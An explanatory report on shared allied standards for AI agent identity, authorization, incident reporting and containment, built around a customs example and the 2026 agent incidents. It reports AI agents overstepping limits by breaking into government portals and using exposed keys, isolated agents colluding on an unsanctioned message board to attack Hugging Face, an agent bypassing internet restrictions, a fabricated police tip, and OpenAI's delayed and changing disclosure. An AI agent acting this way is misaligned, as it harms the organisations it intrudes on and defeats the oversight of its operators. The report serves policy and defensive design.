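# Shared allied standards for AI agent identity, authorization, incident reporting and containment

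## What would an allied framework for AI agents cover, and what exists already?

An AI agent is a system that uses an AI model and software tools to take actions toward a goal with limited human supervision. The model is usually a large language model, a program trained on huge amounts of text to predict which words come next. The surrounding software provides the tools, such as a web browser, a database, an email account or a payment system. While a chatbot only replies with text, an agent asked to file a form opens the website, fills in the fields, works around any error messages and submits the form. Some agents also start other agents, known as sub-agents, and give them parts of the task.

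AI agents work over the internet, often reaching computers in other countries. An allied framework for them would be a set of rules and technical specifications shared by governments that already cooperate on security. It would cover how to identify an agent, check and withdraw its authority, report its failures in comparable terms, and stop it. As of late November 2026, no such framework appears to exist. Five countries have issued one detailed piece of joint guidance, and there are several declarations and much national law and standards work that nobody has yet coordinated.

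### One customs form, three countries

Suppose a furniture maker in country B pays a local logistics firm to handle its export paperwork. The firm uses an AI agent that runs on rented servers in country A. The agent connects to country C's customs website and submits a declaration for a container of chairs.

The furniture maker is the principal, the person or organisation on whose behalf an agent acts. The logistics firm is the operator, which runs the agent and sets its task, tools and limits. The customs service is the relying party, which receives the agent's request and must decide whether to allow it. The company in country A that owns the servers has no control over the declaration, but it can switch off the machine and may hold records that nobody else has.

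The customs officials first need to know who is acting (identity). A network request reveals little more than an address in country A, so the agent has to present a credential, which is evidence, usually cryptographic, of who it is or what it may do. Officials can check a credential only if they already trust some issuer or key, called a trust anchor. If country C accepts only its own national issuers, its officials cannot distinguish a genuine agent from country B from an impostor.

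Confirming an agent's identity does not establish its authorization, meaning what it may do. The furniture maker may have allowed the firm to file new declarations but not to amend old ones or claim refunds, and the firm has passed part of that permission to the agent. Delegation is passing on a defined part of one's authority, and revocation is withdrawing it before it expires. Eurasia Review's opinion piece *The Next AI Incident May Have No Hacker* distinguishes identity from authorization with the example of a purchasing agent that may compare offers but not place an order.

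Then there is the matter of what anyone must report when things go wrong (incidents). The failure need not look like a break-in. GovTech Review's *ASD says beware of AI agents taking unexpected actions* (2026) describes an AI assistant that altered an Australian gym-booking system to reserve classes further ahead than the gym permitted, and removed another customer from a waiting list. The user had not explicitly approved this, and the assistant could not undo it. Move the same behaviour into the customs system and the injured party is a stranger in country C, while the firm that could explain what happened sits in country B. Agents have already crossed borders in this way: in September 2026 Australia's prime minister confirmed that an OpenAI agent had accessed nonpublic files on the country's Medicare statistics portal, according to Biometric Update's *Who sets the rules for AI agent identity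 and accountability?*

Somebody also has to be able to contain the agent, which means keeping it inside its permitted environment, and stopping it and limiting the effects if it leaves. Customs officials can block the account but cannot switch off the agent, which may carry on elsewhere or return with another credential. The operator or the server company can switch it off, but neither necessarily answers to country C.

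The four questions are distinct, but a gap in the answer to one weakens the answers to the others. In June 2026 a US government directive required the AI developer Anthropic to suspend foreign nationals' access to two of its models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic could not verify users' nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for everyone for 18 days, Biometric Update reports. That episode concerned human users, but the same problem applies to agents. A customs service that cannot tell one operator's agents from another's can only block all of them or none.

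### What "shared" would have to mean

Two governments could agree that all four questions matter and still have incompatible systems, statistics and laws, which are three separate problems.

Technical interoperability means that systems can read each other's credentials. The customs service's software recognises the format of the agent's credential and can verify its signature. Once a common specification exists, engineers can test this in an afternoon.

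Common meaning, which requires two countries to count the same event the same way, is harder to test. Voluntary US practices of October 2026 define a "control incident" as, roughly, significant uninstructed actions by an agent that compromise the limits on its task or on human oversight, and distinguish these from actions directed by an adversary. Suppose country B adopts that definition, while country C classifies every unauthorised change to a government record as hacking. If the logistics firm's agent alters somebody else's declaration, B records a control incident and C records a cyberattack. Their figures are then not comparable, and C's investigators may spend their first days looking for a nonexistent intruder. The Eurasia Review piece argues that a developer, a foreign evaluator, a cloud provider and a user who share one system need a comparable account of what the agent did, which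 boundary it crossed and what followed. A warning that the agent behaved unexpectedly does not provide this.

Legal interoperability means that one country accepts the other's checks. Country C may be able to read the agent's credential and agree with B about what counts as an incident, but still insist on doing its own inspection of the logistics firm. Under an arrangement called mutual recognition, countries agree to accept checks or certificates made in the other country. Digital credentials for people still work poorly across borders, Biometric Update notes, and even a United Nations convention on AI would leave open whether one jurisdiction would recognise an evaluation carried out in another.

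The instruments also differ. A technical standard is a specification exact enough for firms to build systems that work together without consulting each other. Voluntary guidance is optional advice from a public body. A law creates duties and usually penalties. Crowell & Moring's *American and Allied Cyber Agencies Issue First Joint Guidance* (2026), a law firm's note to clients, covers a current example of each: the agent standards initiative that the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) launched in February 2026, the allied guidance of May 2026, and the European Union's AI Act. A standard can specify how an agent authenticates itself and what evidence it must leave behind, but governments have to decide who must comply, who inspects them and what happens after a failure. An allied framework would therefore need some of each instrument.

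### The joint guidance of May 2026

The nearest thing to an allied text is the Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026). Six agencies from five countries wrote it: the Directorate's Australian Cyber Security Centre, the national cyber security centres of Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom, and two US bodies, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA). CISA (2026) announced its release on 1 May. The five countries make up the Five Eyes intelligence partnership. According to Crowell & Moring, this was their first joint cybersecurity guidance specifically on agents, after more general texts on AI security in 2023 and 2024.

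The agencies sort the dangers into five groups, starting with privilege risks. In their example, a company lets an agent handle procurement and, for convenience, gives it wide access to finance systems, email and contracts. The company reviews those permissions only at the start. An attacker compromises a minor tool that the agent uses, inherits the agent's access, changes contracts and approves payments. The logs look normal because a trusted agent carried out every step. Security engineers call this a "confused deputy" attack, in which somebody with little authority gets a program with a lot of authority to act for them.

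Design and configuration risks come from choices made before the agent starts work, such as checking its permissions only at start-up, so that an old approval still applies after circumstances have changed. Behaviour risks arise when the agent pursues its goal in a way its designers did not foresee. The agencies give the example of an agent told to maximise a system's uptime, which disables security updates because they require a restart. Structural risks arise from the connections between agents and tools. For example, one agent may invent a fact that the next accepts as true and passes on. Accountability risks arise when several agents each make part of a decision and it is unclear from the scattered logs which of them caused an error such as a wrong payment.

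On identity and authorization, the agencies advise developers to give each agent its own cryptographic identity and keys, and organisations to keep a trusted registry of agents and refuse access to any agent missing from it. Credentials should be short-lived, and systems should check permission at each request. Agents should not be able to change their own privileges, and any delegation should have an expiry time and a record of who granted what. On containment, the agencies recommend isolating risky agents, keeping a way to roll back to a known good state, and making agents stop and refer the matter to a person when uncertain. A human should approve any high-impact action beforehand, and designers or operators, never the agent, should decide which actions need approval.

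All this rests on a cautious general rule that agents should handle only low-risk, non-sensitive tasks and never have broad or unrestricted access. Read strictly, the rule might prohibit using an agent for the customs declaration at all.

The guidance has gaps once an agent operates outside its own organisation. It advises organisations to prioritise the review of "high-risk incidents", and mentions cases in which a safeguard triggers or a human reviewer refuses an action, but it does not define an incident in a way that two countries could both apply. It also provides no shared reporting channel. It encourages organisations to pass intelligence to trusted partners, but the only contact it gives for reporting an incident is an Australian website and telephone number on the last page.

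The guidance also does not cover recognition of foreign credentials. Each organisation keeps its registry for its own use, and nothing in the text would help a service in country C decide whether to trust an entry in a registry in country B. Two organisations could both follow the guidance and still have software that cannot read the other's credentials, because the agencies offer developers a choice of managed identity services, decentralised identifiers (which do not depend on a central issuer) or public key infrastructure (the system of certificates behind secure websites).

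The agencies wrote the document for organisations that build, buy and run agents, and they acknowledge that the relevant standards are immature. It isn't binding, but governments can turn advice into requirements when they buy software. Crowell & Moring expect that it may inform the cybersecurity requirements that the US Defense Department is preparing for the AI it acquires.

### AI, SI and other drifting words

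Some basic vocabulary already differs between texts. The May guidance advises developers to construct each agent as a "distinct principal". In computer security, a principal is anything that has its own identity. In the customs example, the principal is the furniture maker, the party the agent acts for. A drafter who confused the two senses could make the agent answerable for its own actions.

A more visible split opened on 29 September 2026, when President Donald Trump signed the White House's executive order *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (2026). It requires US federal agencies to write "super intelligence" and "SI" instead of "artificial intelligence" and "AI". The scope has not changed so far, because SI means the same technologies that US statute already defines as artificial intelligence, according to the full text in Hindustan Times' *Donald Trump issues order ‘inaugurating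 era of Super Intelligence’*. MeriTalk's *Trump Orders Agencies to Replace ‘AI’ With ‘Super Intelligence’* notes that agencies need not revise older regulations or contracts, so both vocabularies remain in use.

The renaming extended to NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the office an ally would be most likely to contact. The center, which tests AI models and works on voluntary standards, is now the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). ExecutiveGov credits the October incident practices to CAISSI, CISA and the NSA's "Super Intelligence Security Center". Two of the agencies that wrote about "agentic AI" with their allies in May were writing about SI by October, while Britain and Canada kept the old term.

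For now, this makes official documents harder to search, but it could become a bigger problem. The order gave the president's science adviser 60 days, until 28 November, to propose a statutory definition of SI and assess whether it should "modify, expand upon, or otherwise supersede" the existing definition of AI. If Congress adopted a definition with different boundaries, an American report of an SI incident and a Canadian report of an AI incident would no longer cover the same systems.

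### Has any government proposed the whole framework?

By late November 2026 several governments had proposed parts of an allied framework for AI agents, but none appears to have published a text that covers identity, authorization, incident reporting and containment together. Cyber agencies have written in detail about identity and authorization within a single organisation, while political leaders have endorsed cross-border reporting and shutdown in general terms.

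The plan that comes closest to legal interoperability is the Cabinet Office's *UK-Canada renewed AI security partnership* (2026), announced on 13 October. The two governments commit to work together on interoperable standards "to enable recognition" of appropriate AI security practices, and to share information, using Five Eyes channels for sensitive reporting. That is the right goal for the customs problem. However, the announcement does not mention agents, their credentials or how to stop them, and the two countries have yet to write the standards.

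Proposals involving larger groups of countries are broader. On 21 September the president of Finland and the prime minister of Norway launched A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models, which 22 leaders signed, including those of Australia, Canada, Germany and Singapore. According to Biometric Update's summary, the signatories ask governments to coordinate common standards and share reports of serious incidents. Five days later Singapore's foreign minister proposed a UN Framework Convention on AI Safeguards, which would begin with comparable testing methods and cross-border incident reporting. Negotiations have not started.

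The *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (Government.nl, 2026) followed on 10 November. BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security* reports that six countries (Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway) and ten companies signed it. The companies agreed to some independent testing, early warnings and shutting down systems that go wrong, and the signatories also promised common technical standards, monitoring and reporting. These commitments cover two of the four parts of the framework, incidents and containment, but only in principle. BetaKit lists no commitment on identifying agents or checking their delegated authority, and says enforcement remains unclear. The French safety group CeSIA criticised the text as too weak, as Stanciuc (2026) reports in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call*. Of the five countries whose agencies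 wrote the May guidance, only Canada was among the first signatories.

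## What did the agent incidents of 2026 show about cross-border notification?

In June 2026 an agent belonging to the US company OpenAI broke into an Australian government server, and OpenAI took 84 days to inform Australia. The case crossed a border, as in the customs example. Agents from OpenAI and its rival Anthropic also got into other organisations' systems that year, but this case is the best documented because an Australian minister tabled almost 100 pages of emails and text messages about it in parliament in November.

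### The Medicare portal

OpenAI was training and testing an experimental model that lacked the full safeguards of its public products. One task was to research government spending per person on medicines for skin conditions in the state of Victoria, according to a company statement reported in IT-Online's *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches* (2026). The model was supposed to answer from published statistics.

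The agent first tried and failed to get non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare. It then tried the Medicare Statistics Reporting Service, a website where researchers look up aggregate figures on Australia's public health insurance scheme. When the site blocked some of its requests, the agent broke in. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) puts the break-in at around 4 to 5 a.m. on 19 June, eastern Australian time. Most accounts give the date as 18 June because it was still 18 June in the United States.

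Services Australia, the agency that runs the portal, did not notice. OpenAI noticed only on 11 August, 54 days later, while searching the logs of its earlier training and testing. It began that search because its agents had attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, in July. Information Age reports that the search covered "billions" of runs.

Another 30 days passed before OpenAI told Australia. The company explained that it was "validating and investigating the facts", as quoted in ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’*. In early September, before the notice, Australia's deputy prime minister, Richard Marles, travelled to California to meet OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI Australia data breach reinforces PM Albanese’s AI safeguards push* (2026). Marles has since said he did not know what Altman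 knew at that point.

OpenAI's notice arrived at 2.42 a.m. on Thursday 10 September, as an email about a "security vulnerability" sent to an address where Services Australia collects cybersecurity tips from the public. Nobody noticed it that day. A security team found it at 2.12 p.m. on Friday during a daily check of the inbox, started validating the claim on Monday, and confirmed the vulnerability on Tuesday 15 September. Services Australia reported the matter to the Australian Cyber Security Centre the same day, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Agent Hacked Australia’s Medicare Portal, Government Launches Probe* (2026).

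The prime minister's office, the National Cyber Security Coordinator and Australia's AI Safety Institute learned of the breach nine days after the email. Government staff worried that OpenAI might announce it before they were ready. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese made it public on 24 September, Australian time.

### What the agent obtained

Neither OpenAI nor the Australian government has found evidence that the agent reached patient records. What it did reach is less settled.

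In the email of 10 September, OpenAI wrote that the model had read parts of internal program files and settings, obtained a list of files, and created a small test file on the server, and that the company had found no evidence that the model accessed credentials. Two weeks later, a spokesperson said the information accessed included aggregate health statistics and internal file names, according to Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*. OpenAI's apology of 28 September, *How we will do better for Australia* (2026), however, listed credentials among the things the model had retrieved, as quoted in The Business Times' *OpenAI apologises for Australian government website hack, pledges to rebuild trust*.

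OpenAI reversed its account of the credentials within 18 days. Although the breach was modest, the reversal matters because a stolen credential may give access to other systems, and an agency that believes its credentials are safe has less reason to replace them.

The agents also visited three other government sites. On 24 September Marles said that the agent had interacted with those sites as a member of the public might, and so had acted only in an authorised way. But four days later OpenAI said that its agents had found an exposed access key at the Victorian Department of Health and used it to retrieve reporting settings and aggregate survey statistics. OpenAI could not say how much of this should have been accessible. A crime-mapping tool in New South Wales had also returned operational logs and configuration data. At the Institute of Health and Welfare, the agents had tried and failed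 to bypass access controls, and the material they downloaded appears to have been public.

The Australian government commissioned a rapid review in September. On 10 November it published 18 recommendations, including one to consider mandatory reporting, but not the findings or the report itself (Bot Mutiny, *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach*, 2026). Albanese had said investigators would examine why government systems failed to detect the breach (Cyprus Mail, *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal*, 2026), but there is still no public answer. In their media release, ministers described the incident as unacceptable and OpenAI's disclosure as "inadequate", though Albanese considered the harm to personal privacy minor.

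In its apology, OpenAI accepted that its models had acted without authorization and that it should have handled the response better. Its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, apologised again to a parliamentary committee on 6 October and promised to notify affected parties "promptly and directly" if the company found more incidents, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's Kwon Apologizes to Australia's AI Inquiry* (2026). OpenAI had disclosed an incident involving the New South Wales national parks service the week before, and by 10 October it had given notice of a sixth Australian government site.

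### The other disclosed cases

Hugging Face publicly disclosed an attack before OpenAI knew that its own agents were probably responsible. The attack ran from 11 to 13 July, and Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July. OpenAI discovered its agents' probable role on 20 July, according to its *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026), and then moved to contain them.

METR, a research group that evaluates AI models, published its findings on the agents' conduct in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). During a cybersecurity test, about 1,200 agents that OpenAI had supposedly isolated from one another exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unsanctioned message board, and about 700 joined the attack. METR concluded that their main motive seemed to be understanding how the test was scored.

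On 30 July Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three organisations during misconfigured security tests dating back to April. Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026) reports that a malicious software package from one of the models ran on 15 systems. On 9 October Anthropic revealed that, during a test, one of its models had used the Philadelphia police's tip form to submit an invented tip about an unsolved homicide. Bot Mutiny reports that the police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting the incident "unacceptable".

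OpenAI was much quicker in September. On the 20th, an agent in a training run got past restrictions on its internet access and queried an outside chatbot. OpenAI stopped the run and published a report by the 25th, according to the Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026).

The table sets these cases side by side, with a dash where a detail is missing.

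| Incident | Country of operator | Country of affected party | Time to detection | Time to notification | Channel used |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medicare portal, June | United States | Australia | 54 days, by OpenAI | 84 days after access | Email to a public tips inbox |
| Hugging Face, July | United States | United States | At most 5 days for the victim; 9 days for OpenAI to identify its agents | Victim went public before OpenAI had identified its agents | Public disclosure by the victim |
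| Three organisations, from April | United States | — | — | Up to about 4 months before public disclosure | Public disclosure by Anthropic |
| Philadelphia police tip | United States | United States | About 2 months, including reporting | Within the same 2 months | — |
| Outside chatbot, September | United States | — | At most 5 days | Public report within 5 days | Published incident report |

Most of the evidence on cross-border notification comes from the Medicare case, because the operator and the affected party were both American in the Hugging Face and Philadelphia cases. Much of what follows therefore rests on one country's experience with one company.

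All five also come from training or testing, and they are known only because somebody looked and published. They cannot be used to calculate a failure rate for the agents that businesses use every day. Dividing the known incidents by OpenAI's billions of runs would give a very small rate that may be too low, because the company was still searching those runs in October. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, does report a complete count for its own test. Agents took unauthorized actions on live systems in 10 of its 122 runs (about 8%), with 19 such actions in all. But the agents had internet access and the developers' safeguards were reduced, so this rate is little guide to how often an ordinary agent filing customs forms would do the same.

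Developers also cannot always search the logs of agents in ordinary use. Anthropic's head of safeguards, Dave Orr, told the Australian committee that the company had reviewed hundreds of millions of transcripts and found no unauthorized interaction with Australian government systems. He could not say whether customers had used its models on those systems, because of a policy under which Anthropic retains no data. If such a policy applied in the customs example, the logistics firm might hold the only record of what its agent did.

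People also use agents in deliberate attacks. BleepingComputer reported that a Chinese-speaking attacker used an AI hacking tool together with agents running on Anthropic's Claude against South Korean banks. Researchers found the agents' session histories in directories that the attacker had left open. If the attacker had secured those directories, investigators might have struggled to establish that an agent was involved.

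### Where the time went

The Australian prime minister's office heard about the Medicare break-in 93 days after it happened. Nobody knew about it for the first 54 days. OpenAI then knew for 30 days before Australia did, and the news took another nine days to move through the Australian government to the prime minister's office.

A reporting deadline would not have shortened the 54 days, because nobody can report an incident they haven't noticed. Better monitoring on either side might have. OpenAI ignored employees who complained, months before the Hugging Face attack, that it was not monitoring its tests satisfactorily, according to a New York Times report cited in *When AI Agents Break In, Governments Shouldn't Be Stuck With the Cleanup* (Stone, 2026).

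The 30 days are harder to excuse. A developer needs some time to check its findings, because a search through billions of runs will probably produce false alarms, and each one passed on makes work for somebody else. But Services Australia confirmed the vulnerability four days after finding the email, including a weekend. While OpenAI was checking, the weakness in the portal presumably stayed open to anyone else who found it. A short warning in mid-August, even an incomplete one, could have let the agency close it about a month earlier.

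Australia had contact points available during the last nine days. It was the only country whose reporting website and telephone number appeared in the allied guidance of May. OpenAI also had about 75 staff in Australia, according to a commercial directory, and had retained a firm with four registered lobbyists. Stone quotes a senior government figure who joked that AI companies were always in touch to lobby or sell subscriptions: "They know our phone numbers; it’s mad that they didn’t use them."

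OpenAI had labelled the event a vulnerability, and a tips inbox is a reasonable place to report one. The label probably delayed the response, because staff who receive a vulnerability report start by checking whether the flaw exists, as Services Australia did on the Monday and Tuesday. If the report had described an intrusion on a known date, staff might have started by asking who got in and what they took, and more senior people might have heard sooner. There was no agreed contact for reporting an intrusion by a foreign company's agent, where someone on duty would read the message and be required to pass it up.

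There was also no agreed name for such an event. OpenAI wrote to the agency about a vulnerability, spoke to the press about "misaligned model activity", and in its apology called the episode a new kind of cyber incident. Australian ministers wrote of a "rogue AI agent" that had "infiltrated" government websites. In its annual threat report, the Australian Signals Directorate treated agents' unintended actions as a new source of threats alongside criminals and hostile states, according to The Straits Times' *Australia warns of ‘unprecedented’ AI threat*. Such different descriptions could easily lead to mismatched records like those in the customs example, whether or not the breach met any legal definition.

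Even after the notice, the Australians depended on OpenAI for many of the facts, and the company offered a briefing and supporting evidence. Stone objects that AI companies hold almost all the evidence an affected organisation needs, which gives them great power over the response and liability. The changed account of the credentials supports his objection, because an agency that could have checked the relevant logs itself might not have had to wait 18 days for the correction. Stone also asked officials how much staff time the investigation had taken, and nobody could tell him.

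Hugging Face knew about the attack within days, but the published dates suggest that it did not know whose agents were responsible. If so, it could not ask the operator to switch them off, and could only defend its own systems until OpenAI made the connection a week after the attack had ended. An emergency telephone number would not have helped without a way to identify the operator. In the Medicare case, a request to stop the agent would have been pointless by September because the break-in was long over.

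### What better identity standards would have changed

A reliable way to identify agents would not have prevented the Medicare breach, because an agent that breaks in does not present a credential. OpenAI told Services Australia that its model had not needed a private account or password.

Requiring agents to identify themselves might have helped with attribution. The agent began by using the portal as a researcher would. If the portal had required agents to identify themselves for ordinary use, the agency's logs could have linked those early requests to OpenAI and given investigators a name to start from. But Services Australia was not investigating, because nobody had noticed anything wrong. Hugging Face had noticed, so a name in its logs would have been much more useful, provided that the agents had identified themselves at some point before they attacked.

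The Victorian key is a more awkward case because the agents did present a credential, which they had found unsecured. A system that accepts a key from anyone who holds it will also accept it from an agent. A registry of trustworthy agents would therefore have made no difference unless the health department's system also checked that the key belonged to the party using it.

Identity standards look most useful in a case like the one in Philadelphia, where the model filled in a public form without breaking into any system. A label marking the sender as an agent under test could have spared the police a false lead, if the form had a place for one and Anthropic had attached it. Identity standards could also help the customs agent, whose operator has good reason to want officials in country C to recognise it, since they may otherwise reject its declaration.

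## How can a service abroad know which agent it is dealing with and who answers for it?

If the logistics firm wants country C's customs service to accept its agent, it has to supply evidence that officials can check without knowing the firm. The cryptography for this is old and reliable, and websites and passports already depend on it. Deciding what the evidence should cover and whose assurances a foreign government should accept is harder.

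### How an agent proves who it is

The proof uses a pair of linked numbers called keys. The agent's software keeps the private key secret and can give the public key to anyone. Anyone with the public key can check whether a signature was made with the private key, but cannot feasibly work out the private key.

Before the agent contacts customs, the firm asks an issuer for a credential. The issuer does its own check, for example that the firm is on country B's company register. It then signs a short statement containing the agent's name, its public key and an expiry date. By signing, the issuer vouches that the key belongs to the agent.

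The agent presents the credential when it connects, but anybody who had copied the credential could do the same. The customs server therefore sends a new random number each time, and the agent signs it with its private key. An impostor without the key cannot produce the signature, and a signature recorded from an earlier exchange will not match the new number.

The server then checks the issuer's signature, the expiry date and any notice of revocation, and looks for the issuer among its trust anchors. An issuer that is not an anchor may still be certified by one, directly or through other issuers, so the server follows the chain of certificates until it reaches an anchor or the chain ends. If it finds no anchor, even valid signatures give the officials no useful assurance, because anyone can set up as an issuer and vouch for themselves.

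Many agents today sign nothing and instead carry an API key or a "bearer token", a string that works for whoever presents it. In August 2026 NIST's *Back to the Future* warned that these strings do not prove identity and that people often leave them unprotected in configuration files and logs. The exposed key that OpenAI's agents found at the Victorian Department of Health may have been of this kind. NIST points to a protocol, Demonstrated Proof-of-Possession, that ties a token to a private key so that a thief needs both to use it. In September NIST (2026) finalised its guidelines on protecting tokens from misuse.

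Other agents use a person's account. FedScoop's *The zero-trust controls federal agencies need for autonomous AI* points out that the log may then show that an employee's account opened a file, but not whether the employee or an agent did so. Both practices seem common. *AI Identity* (Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung, 2026) cites industry figures that only 21.9% of organisations treat agents as independent identities, while 45.6% run them on shared keys. If the logistics firm cannot tell its own agents apart, customs officials abroad cannot do so either.

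### Four kinds of credential

A workload identity is a credential for a running piece of software. The best-known system is SPIFFE (Secure Production Identity Framework for Everyone), an open standard that many companies use inside their own networks. A company's platform inspects the program requesting a credential, including where it is running, and issues one that typically expires within hours. Otsuka and colleagues judge this the most mature way to authenticate an agent, but note that it "authenticates the container and not the content".

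Each SPIFFE name belongs to a "trust domain", usually one company. Two domains can exchange public keys and then accept each other's documents, but a customs service would have to do this with every firm that files declarations. WIMSE (Workload Identity in Multi-System Environments), a project of the Internet Engineering Task Force, builds on SPIFFE so that software can carry its identity between systems. NIST still describes WIMSE as an emerging standard.

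An organisational certificate is better evidence of who answers for the agent. A certificate authority checks that a company exists, then signs a certificate that names it. But the certificate identifies the company rather than any particular agent. If the logistics firm used one certificate for all its agents, customs could not block one agent without blocking them all.

Verifiable credentials are more flexible. They are signed sets of claims in a standard format, which the holder keeps and presents when needed. AGNTCY's *Identity*, the documentation for a framework that connects agents, proposes using them to authenticate agents and the tool servers they use. An issuer can put almost any claim into a credential, such as who operates the agent or which tests it passed. But two countries can read the same credential and disagree about what "verified operator" means.

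The verifiable Legal Entity Identifier (vLEI) narrows that disagreement. It is a cryptographic version of the Legal Entity Identifier, a 20-character code that banks and regulators use to tell companies apart across borders, even when their names are similar or translated. The Global Legal Entity Identifier Foundation, a Swiss non-profit, approves the organizations that check companies and issue their credentials. Each credential covers the company and the people who represent it, so the logistics firm would still need to use its credential to vouch for the agent's own key.

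These credentials work better together. The firm could prove its legal identity with a vLEI or an organisational certificate, then issue each running agent a short-lived workload credential linked to that identity. SpruceID (2026), a digital identity company, recommends a similar division, with a long-lived identity tied to the organisation and short-lived permissions for each task.

Specialists disagree about whether such combinations are enough. *A Novel Zero-Trust Identity Framework for Agentic AI* (2025) calls the traditional systems "fundamentally inadequate" for large groups of interacting agents. NIST wants to build on them. Biometric Update's *Traceable evidence will form the basis of AI agents* reports that Ryan Galluzzo, who leads NIST's digital identity programme, said its respondents were split between evolution and revolution, with more favouring evolution. *Identity Management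 for Agentic AI* (South, 2025), a white paper for the OpenID Foundation, finds that current methods work well inside one trust domain but may fall short across several. Existing tools look sufficient for the customs declaration, which involves one firm and one agent, if the two countries can agree on issuers. The case for something new is stronger when agents hire other agents.

### When is it still the same agent?

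Suppose the firm's agent has filed declarations for six months without trouble. Then, within one week, the firm switches it to a newer model, rewrites its standing instructions (the system prompt), adds a payment tool, and runs forty copies at once on a busy day. Is this still the agent that country C accepted in the spring?

Otsuka and colleagues separate four things that people call an agent's identity: the trained model, the configured agent with its prompt and tools, the running copy, and the authority delegated to it. All forty copies on Thursday have the same model and configuration, but each is a separate running program. OpenAI's guidance for businesses similarly separates the responsible user or organisation from the agent, its runtime and its task.

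The officials need different information for different purposes. To hold somebody responsible, they need to know the operator, which did not change all week. To check whether last spring's tests still apply, they need to know the configuration, which changed three times. To trace or stop one bad declaration, they need to know which of the forty copies filed it.

Under a workable rule, an agent would keep its name as long as its operator and purpose stayed the same, get a new version number whenever its model, prompt or tools changed, and have a separate credential for each running copy. The customs service would then see, on Thursday, one agent in its fourth version, running as forty copies.

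Some changes to an agent should also require a new approval. The Kantara Initiative, an industry body for digital identity, uses the term "identity drift" for an agent whose capabilities change while its trust and authorization levels stay the same, according to Biometric Update's *Kantara finds human identity risk models fall short for AI agents*. Adding a payment tool is a clear example. A credential could include a cryptographic fingerprint of the agent's prompt and tool list, which would show that something had changed without revealing the text. But correcting a comma changes the fingerprint just as adding a payment tool does, so a shared profile would have to list which changes require a new approval. New tools and wider permissions are the obvious candidates.

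Evidence about the model is weaker. Many operators rent a model over the internet and cannot inspect it. Developers publish "model cards" that describe their models, but Otsuka and colleagues note that a card provides no cryptographic guarantee that the model in use is the one described. The entry for the model would therefore usually be the operator's claim, unless the developer signed it too. If agents from ten unrelated firms went wrong on the same day, investigators could still use these entries to check first whether the agents shared a model.

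### The fields in a shared profile

A profile is an agreed way of filling in a credential. The one sketched below has six fields. Countries would need only a common format for some fields, but they would have to agree on what the entries in the others mean.

| Field | What it records | Who could vouch for it | Is an agreed meaning needed? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instance | One running copy of the agent | The operator's platform | No, a unique number in a common format is enough |
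| Operator | The organisation that runs the agent | An issuer that has checked the organisation | Yes, or a hosting company might appear as the operator |
| Accountable legal entity | The company or person that has agreed to answer for the agent | A company register or vLEI issuer | Yes, because company and liability law differ |
| Model and version | The model's name and exact release | The operator, preferably with the developer | Yes, on what counts as a new version |
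| Issuer | The body that signed the credential, and how thoroughly it checked | A trust anchor | Yes, on the level of checking |
| Expiry | The time when the credential stops working | The issuer | No, if everyone uses the same time standard |

The accountable legal entity will cause the most argument. SpruceID wants an agent's identity data to lead back to "a responsible legal person", but Otsuka and colleagues found that no jurisdiction had established a liability framework for autonomous agents. Although a credential cannot settle in advance whether a court would hold the logistics firm, its parent company or the model's developer liable, it can record that a named company has agreed to answer calls about the agent, preserve the records and accept legal papers. Countries could probably agree to require those commitments without first harmonising their liability laws.

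A seventh field, for the under-test label that the Philadelphia police lacked, would be easy to add. The principal's name and the agent's permissions change from task to task, so they belong in a separate, shorter-lived credential.

### NIST's ten tenets

The most developed government work on these questions comes from NIST's National Cybersecurity Center of Excellence (NCCoE), which builds and documents example security systems. *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, February 2026) asked the public what information an agent's identity needs, whether it should be fixed or change with the task, and whether it should be tied to particular hardware, software or organisations. It received more than 600 responses.

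The concept paper focused on agents inside an enterprise, where the organisation has more control, and left "external agents from untrusted sources" for possible later work. The logistics firm's agent is an external agent of this kind to country C's customs service. The NCCoE has since decided to look at consumer uses too. NIST considers these harder because a business has little control over the identity of a customer's agent and may not be able to tell the agent from the customer.

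On 27 October NIST published ten design tenets in a blog post, *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth, 2026). According to Biometric Update's *NIST sets 10 principles for AI agent identity and authorization*, the tenets start from the idea that an agent has its own accountable identity, separate from those of the people and systems it works for. Investigators should be able to trace the agent back to whoever launched it.

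The tenets also limit what that identity can do. An agent should have only the access it needs, for a limited time, and the organisation should be able to revoke it. People should be involved when the stakes are higher. The rules on what an agent may do should sit outside the part of the system that chooses which actions to attempt, so that a malicious instruction hidden in a web page cannot widen the agent's access. Decisions to grant access should be deterministic, meaning that the same request under the same rules always gets the same answer. The agent's actions should go into a log that it cannot alter and that would show signs of tampering.

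NIST intends organisations to combine the tenets according to risk. For example, stopping a confused deputy attack requires combining controlled delegation, minimal access, separate rules and deterministic decisions.

NIST acknowledges that today's standards and technology do not yet fully meet every tenet. In an April survey, Otsuka and colleagues rated SPIFFE and WIMSE as ready for use. They found that OAuth 2.0, the usual standard for granting software access to an account, handles one step of delegation well but cannot follow authority through several agents. These findings suggest that the largest shortfall is in tracing an agent's actions back through a chain of other agents, which is harder than giving the agent its own identity.

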